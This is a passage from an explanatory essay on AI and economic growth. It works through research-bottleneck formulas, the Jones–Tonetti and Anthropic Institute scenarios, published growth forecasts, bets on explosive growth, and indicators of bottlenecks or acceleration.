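speed-up = (1 / (⅔ × share of their tasks that researchers keep))^(1/(1−σ))

The next table uses this formula and assumes that machines are infinitely good at everything they do, so its figures are upper limits. Jones's calculations use the second column of results, and the first applies Jones and Tonetti's σ:

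| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with σ = 0.3 | Speed-up with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 13 | 36 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 |

Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative. To reach it, AI has to take over at least 53 percent of researchers' tasks if σ is 0.5, and 70 percent if σ is 0.3, however productive it is at them. Past that point, the productivity required falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. With a σ of 0.5, AI that does 60 percent of the tasks has to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, while AI that does 80 percent has to be only about ten times as productive.

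The value of 0.5 comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones that covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated it from differences between people who worked together, so it may not hold for machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced by anything like that multiple. This makes a high σ in research hard to believe, though it doesn't distinguish 0.5 from 0.3.

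These speed-ups would also fade as ideas became harder to find. With a φ of −2, a tenfold increase in research effort eventually makes the stock of ideas 2.2 times as large, and a 225-fold increase makes it about six times as large. The effect on output would then be limited a second time, because industries are complements as well. If research made half of the economy ten times as productive and did nothing for the other half, output would rise by only 82 percent, assuming a σ of 0.5 and no workers moving between the halves. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, and it means that rapid progress in a few sciences would not be enough to make output jump.

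#### Experiments and computing power

Fields differ in how much of the work is thinking. Jones expects that a sufficiently capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design. Progress might speed up only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

AI research happens entirely on computers, but unlike mathematics it depends on experiments that need chips, because those experiments are training runs. Suppose a laboratory spends half of its research budget on staff and half on chips for experiments, and AI then does all of the staff's work for free. With a σ of 0.5, the laboratory works twice as fast if it keeps the same chips, and four times as fast if it spends the saved salaries on more of them. If every laboratory tried to buy more chips at once, chip prices would rise, and the gain would be closer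 to twofold until manufacturers could meet the demand.

#### The choice of problem

Research also has a lag at its beginning, when someone has to choose what to study. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into questions, ideas, designs and tests, and says AI is currently best at generating designs. In drug discovery, that means proposing candidates from roughly 10^60 drug-like molecules. But someone first has to choose which disease target to pursue, and there is no clear objective for scoring that choice as there is for scoring a molecule. Searching for molecules faster gains little if the target turns out to have nothing to do with the disease.

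AI already seems to affect which problems researchers choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites an analysis of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Natural scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The most productive scientists may have adopted AI first, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. The narrowing fits a worry that AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, had the opposite effect by increasing basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

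Competition could narrow the choice further. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a successful innovator has a monopoly until a rival produces something better. AI makes it easier for both innovators and their rivals to combine ideas from distant fields, so the monopoly ends sooner. Under some conditions, firms attempt more radical innovations as the automated share of research rises, then turn to small, safe improvements once it passes a threshold. Growth can still rise after that, because innovations come more often, or it can start to fall. Counting papers or patents would not distinguish the radical innovations from the small ones.

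### Two simulations by Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole loop. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. As machines get better relative to wages, firms use them for more tasks. This raises output, a fixed share of which pays for research that produces more ideas. Research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so it is automated to the same degree as production. This assumption keeps the model simple but leaves out delays specific to research, such as a five-year drug trial.

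They ran the simulation with two sets of numbers. One continues the record of American private business since 1950. The other supposes that machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | Past business trends | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Improvement in machines when ideas grow by 1% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
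| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |

With past business trends, growth accelerates so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. With the computer industry's numbers, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

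This second simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the American economy has not had, so its dates are more useful as counts of years from the start. If machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace, growth would near 10 percent about 20 years later and explode within 40. Jones and Tonetti consider the two sets of numbers extremes and expect something in between.

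#### Three end states

The historical data don't show whether machines will learn the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities. In the first, machines never learn 3 percent of tasks. Growth rises for a while and then falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the second, machines learn every task by some date, and growth explodes. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

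With past business trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so an economist could not tell from growth statistics during that time whether a permanent bottleneck lay ahead. With the computer industry's numbers, the paths separate within decades, and whether any task is permanently human becomes an urgent question much sooner.

The third case is the hardest to predict, because people always do some of the work and growth may still explode. The outcome depends on a measure of increasing returns that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Like the condition that Aghion and colleagues give, it is the size of a 1 percent improvement in ideas after one trip around the loop. When ideas grow by 1 percent, people become 0.5 percent more productive and machines 4.13 percent. Machines' share of income settles at about 36 percent, and the gain from machines counts 0.57 times, which is 36/64 before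 rounding. Research then turns each 1 percent rise in output into a third of a percent more ideas, because φ is −2. For past business trends, this gives:

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

Φ is 2.06 with the computer industry's figure of 9.96 in place of 4.13. When Φ is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last and growth explodes, even with a constant population, whereas below 1 the rounds get smaller and growth settles at a constant rate.

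A Φ of 0.95 still allows very fast growth in the long run. When Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 percent a year. The simulated economy moves toward that rate from the start but takes centuries to get close. If the population stopped growing, growth in income per person would eventually fade to zero.

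At the other extreme, when Φ is 2.06, the explosion still takes 23 years in a simplified, single-equation version of the model. It takes about 40 years in the full simulation, because the remaining human tasks keep slowing the economy until machines have taken over almost all of them.

### When fast automation overcomes bottlenecks

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reach a more optimistic conclusion in a 2026 model. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The rule that human tasks eventually limit output when σ is below 1 applies to a fixed set of human tasks, and in this model the set keeps shrinking.

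Jones and Tonetti's numbers are enough to derive how fast is fast enough in an economy with a single kind of research:

1. Ideas grow by 1 percent. Since φ is −2, research effort now has to rise by 3 percent for ideas to keep growing at the same rate.
2. The new ideas make people 0.5 percent more productive at the tasks they still do.
3. The new ideas also let machines take over k percent of the remaining human tasks. People concentrate on the rest, which raises output by k/(1 − σ) percent, or 1.43k percent when σ is 0.3.
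4. Research effort rises in line with output. Growth accelerates if 0.5 + 1.43k is more than 3, so k has to exceed 1.75.

In the simulation based on past business trends, ideas grow by 1 percent a year and machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks, which is just short of the threshold. In the one based on the computer industry, machines take over about 4 percent, far above it.

A lower σ raises the threshold without making it unreachable. Even at a σ of 0, growth accelerates if k exceeds 2.5, because each automated task frees people for the ones that remain. At a σ of 0.5, the threshold is 1.25, and automation at the pace since 1950 would be enough for an eventual explosion. The process would stop if people always kept some minimum share of tasks. If that minimum were 3 percent, k would fall to zero as their share approached it. The gain until then could still be very large. With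 a σ of 0.3, concentrating all workers on 3 percent of tasks instead of 19 percent raises output about 14-fold, provided that machines do the other tasks in abundance.

Davidson and his co-authors also allow for a network of industries in which discoveries in one can help research in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI software eventually makes chips 0.8 percent better through improved design tools, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips eventually makes software 1.5 percent better through larger experiments. A 1 percent improvement in software then leads to a further improvement in software of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 percent, so the two accelerate together even if neither could alone. Whether total output also accelerates depends on how much these improvements speed up research on building, energy and medicine.

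#### Would the past parameters still hold?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises several objections to Jones and Tonetti's simulation, and each amounts to changing one of these numbers. The first is that the simulation assumes each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks holding them back. Doing so would raise k. But this incentive is not new, as Clancy said of rising wages, and firms already had it when they achieved the 1.7 percent.

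A second objection is that AI might change research itself. It could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would make extra spending yield more. Small changes of this kind would have large effects because Φ, at 0.95, is so close to 1. If φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ would rise to 1.4. If φ stayed at −2 but a 1 percent increase in research spending produced 1.1 percent more research effort instead of 1 percent, Φ would be 1.05. Either change would make growth in the slow simulation eventually explode.

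The simulation also treats all ideas alike, so it has no separate loop in which better AI directly speeds up AI research. In its only loop, ideas have to raise output before they can fund more research. A company that uses its models to improve its next models can repeat that cycle much faster, because it doesn't have to wait for the economy to grow. The response to Jones and Tonetti does not offer a model with such a loop, and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

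Errors in the historical estimates could just as easily lower Φ. If the true automation rate were half the language model's estimate, the same arithmetic would give a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of about 1.3 percent a year. The simulations are better evidence about which quantities matter than about whether Φ is above or below 1.

### How much research AI does unaided

Direct evidence exists mainly for AI research, where companies have been trying hardest to automate their own work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) reports that this time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. The horizon therefore grew about sixfold a year.

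Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. If the horizon keeps growing at that pace, the parts of research that resemble them could be automated at nearly the same time. A long horizon is weaker evidence that the rest of research can be automated, because the hard part there is deciding what to try and whether the result means anything.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two tests in which AI agents tried to do such research. In each, the agents worked on the central question of a good research paper that was not yet published, so they could not look up the answer. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all of the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

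This test avoids weaknesses in other ways of testing AI systems that do research. Benchmarks need answers that are easy to check, which rules out open-ended questions. Blind peer reviewers could judge papers written by AI, but they are overstretched, and their verdicts are often poor and depend partly on chance.

Two research questions are a small sample, but AI's success at the engineering and failure at the research as a whole roughly fit Oettl's view that AI is currently best at generating designs. If engineering is half of what AI researchers do and AI does it perfectly, their research would speed up at most five- to ninefold by Benjamin Jones's formula. That would be a very large change for one field, but people would still choose the problems and judge the results, so it would not start a loop that ran without them.

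Tracking the share of research tasks that AI takes over would give better evidence. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading AI company and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. It calls the list a first attempt, and the ratings are its own judgments. Repeating the ratings every year would show whether AI was taking over the remaining tasks at a steady rate, as machines have done in the wider economy, or at a rising rate.

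## Checking published forecasts against their assumptions

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 30 points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 of them. Twelve, including those from the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and Goldman Sachs, are 2.8 points or lower. The other two are 18 points, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

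The highest number is less of a prediction than it looks. Cunningham notes that Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not personally expect the United States to average 30 percent growth over the next ten years. Some institutions publish both modest and extreme scenarios together. Moneywise describes scenarios from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which a "reasonable" AI effect lifts annual growth from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, alongside two others that show a good and a bad singularity.

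### Five inputs to look for

Most of these forecasts use some version of the task model, so a reader can compare them by finding five inputs:

1. The lagging share, meaning how much work people still do at the end of the forecast, preferably as a share of costs. Many forecasts leave out robots, which keeps all physical work in this share.
2. The elasticity of substitution, σ. Some papers give ρ instead, and σ is then 1/(1 − ρ). Potlogea and Ho give GATE's default ρ as −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61.
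3. Whether displaced workers move to lagging tasks, how long they take, and whether they find equipment there to work with.
4. The speed of automation, meaning how much work AI is really doing by a given date and how much it saves on each task.
5. Whether faster research feeds back into growth before the forecast ends.

It also helps to check whether a percentage is total growth or an addition to normal growth. In the next table, a plus sign marks an addition, and a dash means that the forecast does not rest on a figure for that input:

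| Forecast | Work left to people | σ | Displaced workers | Speed of automation | Faster research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 95% of tasks | – | Very few | 4.6% of tasks in ten years | Left out | +0.07 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | 19% of tasks, shrinking | 0.3 | All move | 1.7% of the remainder a year | Included | 2.5% a year per person in 2075 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | Messy, personal or physically scarce work | – | – | Not economy-wide within 10–15 years | Not explosive | 4–5% a year |
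| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 88% of tasks | 0.5 | Move slowly | 12% of tasks by 2030 | Tiny effect | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 19% of tasks, shrinking | 0.3 | All move | About 4% of the remainder a year | Included | 9.6% a year per person in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 70% of tasks | 0.5 | Move slowly | 30% of tasks by 2030 | Tiny effect | 15.4% in 2030 |
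| Korinek and Suh | None in the end | Below 1 | All move | Every task in 20 years | Not the main cause | 18% a year |
| GATE | None in the end | 0.61 | All move | Most tasks within two decades | Included for AI | 30% a year by 2035 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 10% of tasks | 0.5 | All move, with capital | – | Not needed | 100-fold, once |

The speed of automation accounts for most of the difference. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest in Cunningham's collection, starts with the 20 percent of American tasks that AI could affect. Acemoglu expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumes AI cuts the labour cost of each automated task by 27 percent. Labour is a little under three-fifths of total costs, so productivity rises by 0.7 percent over the decade.

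In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, productivity rises by about 13 percent by 2030. The scenario assumes that AI does 30 percent of tasks and cuts the cost of each by 55 percent. That share of tasks is over six times Acemoglu's and is reached in less than half the time, and the saving per task is about twice his.

Changing σ makes little difference over so short a period. Korinek and colleagues give an exact solution for the case in which displaced workers move at once. With the extreme scenario's other inputs, GDP is 43 percent above its path without AI when σ is 0.5, 42 percent above with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and 46 percent above with 0.75. Halving the share of tasks that AI does reduces the gain to 19 percent. AI only roughly doubles productivity on each task it takes over in this scenario, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold case assumes unlimited machine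 work.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. They used Claude as a research and writing assistant and say the views are their own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects, though in one of the scenarios those effects are very small.

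Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. He wrote the two weak-link papers before taking the job. According to a note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proof. He also co-leads a group advising the US central bank on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

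The model divides American workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff do cognitive work and make up 62 percent of employment. AI does not touch the work of everyone else. Each scenario sets how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people actually give it, and how much it saves. The results are for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
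|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
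| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), compares the growth rate in this scenario to the pace that took China from poverty to high technology in 25 years. For comparison, the American economy grew 4.7 percent in the fastest year of the 1990s boom.

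In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent because AI's share of the work is climbing steeply in 2029. Growth would fall back once that climb slowed, because the scenario has no lasting growth effect built in. Research contributes almost nothing by 2030. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been, since research gets a fixed share of GDP and discoveries take decades to add up. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because in their model new ideas do not help AI to automate anything. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is their main reason for stopping at 2030.

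#### Where the extra output comes from

In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity rises by about 13 percent and GDP by 32 percent. Most of the rest of the GDP gain comes from a 56 percent larger capital stock. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth three and a half years of GDP, so the addition is worth nearly two years of GDP. The economy would have to build it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which means investing roughly half of each year's output on top of the usual amount.

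The assumed increase in capital is very hard to believe, even with foreigners lending much of the money. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than they assume. They justify the higher figure by arguing that AI needs mostly computers, which investors worldwide can finance and firms can install within a year or two. When they make capital harder to supply, their scenario still requires a third more capital, but the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher.

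GDP would be 43 percent higher if displaced workers moved to new jobs at once, and slow movement takes about 11 points off that gain. In the model, cognitive jobs equal to about 13 percent of the labour force disappear by 2030. Employment in other occupations rises by a little over a third of that number, and unemployment rises by the rest. Workers who do move earn the full wage of their new occupation immediately, so the model leaves out the months or years when a former bookkeeper would still be slow at electrical work.

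Another assumption makes the gains smaller. In this model, contracts reviewed by AI and contracts reviewed by lawyers are complements, with the same σ of 0.5 as two entirely different tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task. Cheap AI review therefore replaces less of the lawyers' work in the model than it probably would in a real firm.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Among the 3,259 who answered every question, the median implied growth in 2030 was 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario. A quarter gave answers that imply growth of about 10 percent or more.

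### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are arguing against people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, perhaps more than once.

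Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows such rates. They obtain a growth explosion from an extended version of the Solow model, which economists teach to undergraduates. In that model, an economy invests part of its output in machines while some of the existing ones wear out. If every machine needs an operator, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and growth from investment alone eventually stops. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth then continues at a constant rate:

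growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Full automation removes the limit that labour sets on growth, but growth is explosive only if machines also produce a lot of output each year relative to their value. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy invests 25 percent of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. A dollar of American capital now yields about 29 cents of output a year, and at that ratio full automation would bring growth of only 2 percent. If AI raised that yield to a dollar, growth would be 20 percent.

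Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth and argue that all of them would have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend more on messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical inputs, those limit growth.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
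4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The third assumption exposes a gap in the Anthropic Institute's model. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Real firms might hesitate to expand if so many of their customers were losing their jobs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out this effect. The Bennett School of Public Policy similarly complains that most economic studies of AI look at how much more people could produce and rarely consider what they would want the extra output for.

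The fifth assumption, explosive technological progress, looks unnecessary for a short burst of growth. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no help from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain requires none. Such progress would be needed only to keep growth that high after machines had taken over the tasks they could do. The argument depends mostly on the first two assumptions, which correspond to the speed of automation and to σ.

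#### Replies and bets

Potlogea and Ho's work on GATE addresses the second assumption. They lowered σ well below its default and found that growth usually still accelerated greatly within the first five simulated years, which fits the small effect of σ in the extreme scenario. Their result does not address the first assumption, because GATE automates tasks very quickly whatever the value of σ, and its developers do not believe the growth it produces for 2027.

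*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho made in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. It has staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Ho. Imas is not a party to the bet.

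At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill could therefore consider the bet a good one even if he thinks such growth probably won't happen. Moll needs only to believe that the chance is below 20 percent, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

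MacAskill would narrowly win the bet in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4 percent is 16.7 percent in ordinary terms, or around 16 percent per person.

A longer bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses the usual threshold for explosive growth. Matthew Barnett, who built the remote-work model, wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak before 2043. The energy clause would cover a boom that did not show up in GDP statistics.

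### Why argument has changed few minds

Matt Clancy, who debated Besiroglu on this subject in 2023, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026). The participants, 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts, estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. The forecasters' median fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent by the end, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

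The institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend 20 to 80 hours over two months studying one another's arguments, until each could summarise the other side's views in a way that side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

Clancy's explanation is that the arguments are weak evidence, so people reasonably stay close to the beliefs they started with. Suppose a new argument is twice as likely to look convincing in a world heading for such growth as in one that isn't. It should move someone who gives such growth a 5 percent chance to about 10 percent, and someone who gives it 25 percent to 40 percent, which widens the gap between them from 20 to about 30 percentage points. Moving the first person to 25 percent would take evidence more than six times as likely in the fast-growing world as in the other.

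Clancy counts the economic models among the weak arguments because Jones and Tonetti's simulations can produce either ordinary or explosive growth. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders generalise from what they see at work. The economists could be making the same mistake by generalising from 150 years of steady American growth. Besiroglu compared the two groups' forecasts at a Stanford seminar in October 2025. The economists surveyed included Angus Deaton, Robert Gordon and Jones, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

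The models are more useful for turning the dispute into measurable questions. If one person expects AI to be doing 30 percent of all tasks by 2030 and another expects 4 percent, data will soon show which forecast is closer.

### American output and productivity so far

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, gives two figures for American labour productivity at the end of 2025. The headline figure, output per hour, was growing at an annual rate of 1.8 percent, measured over one quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, had grown by only 0.2 percent over a whole year. The two are not quite comparable because they cover different periods, but both are below the growth in output per hour of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which was roughly 3 percent a year.

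Frey concludes that AI will probably disappoint, but low productivity growth at this stage fits all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was affecting 14 percent of tasks and that people were using it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. With gains of 35 to 57 percent wherever people used it, AI would have raised total factor productivity by a total of only 0.3 or 0.4 percent since 2024, too little to detect in the quarterly figures. In their model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

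#### Building data centres and using them

AI also raises GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. Suppose a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $10 billion more on data centres than the year before, half of it on imported chips. Imports don't count towards GDP, so GDP rises by $5 billion, or 0.5 percent. If spending stays at the new level the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, and if it falls, it reduces growth. The gain from using the data centres comes separately, when customers produce more with the same labour and equipment.

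Total factor productivity helps separate the effect of automation from the effect of added investment, because economists calculate it after subtracting the contribution of additional capital. If construction boomed while total factor productivity stayed flat, that would show only that investors expect AI to be useful. Output per hour separates the two effects less well, since it also rises when workers have more equipment.

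Projections of the AI boom need the same caution. In *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, Zitron (2026) criticises a widely read *Wall Street Journal* comparison of AI investment with GDP because six of the eight years it covers (2025 to 2032) are estimates. The *Journal* warned that spending could be substantially lower than estimated.

*Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports an economist's view that only technology companies have benefited from AI so far and that large companies in other industries are cutting back on AI spending. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, but profits are an imperfect guide to output. If competition forces insurers to pass their savings on to customers, for example, AI can raise output without raising any insurer's profit.

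### Signs of a bottleneck and signs of a jump

Pay and prices in lagging work are probably the most informative signs, as long as they are read together with quantities. Rising pay for electricians shows that their work has become scarce relative to everything else, which happens both in a stagnant economy with a severe bottleneck and in the extreme scenario, where pay outside cognitive work rises by a third. The price of rewiring a house, the number of houses rewired and the number of electricians together give a clearer answer:

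| Price of rewiring | Houses rewired | Electricians | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | About the same | About the same | The task is a bottleneck |
| Falling | Rising | Rising | Displaced workers are moving in |
| Falling | Rising | Falling | Machines are taking over the task |
| About the same | Rising | About the same | Better tools are helping electricians keep up with demand |

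The second and fourth rows would mean output could keep growing for a while. The third would be the strongest sign of a coming jump if it appeared in several large lagging occupations within a few years. If it appeared in only one, the savings would mostly make the next bottleneck more expensive.

AI's share of national income, read alongside its price, shows whether AI is spreading to new tasks. Computers' share has shrunk as they got cheaper, so if AI's price fell and its share still rose year after year, AI would probably be taking over new work. If the price of computing were rising, AI's share could grow only because chips were scarce. Labour's share is easier to find in official statistics. In the substantial scenario, it falls by four percentage points between 2026 and 2030, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

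The rate at which displaced workers move into other occupations indicates how much of the gain in output will arrive soon. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in normal times, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one in another kind of occupation, such as building or care. If AI were displacing cognitive workers and the economy were adapting, that percentage should rise. If it stayed the same while unemployment among cognitive workers climbed well above its usual 2.9 percent, AI would be replacing people faster than less automated occupations could absorb them, and part of the rise in output would be delayed.

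Inside firms, the sign to look for is whole workflows running without people. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* summarises work by Imas and co-authors in which the timing of AI's effects depends on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm. After AI passes the first threshold, its use can spread widely while people still connect and check the pieces, as they do in software. The number of people a firm needs for each finished product, such as a settled insurance claim or a released program, would show whether AI has passed the second threshold, which a count of firms using AI would not.
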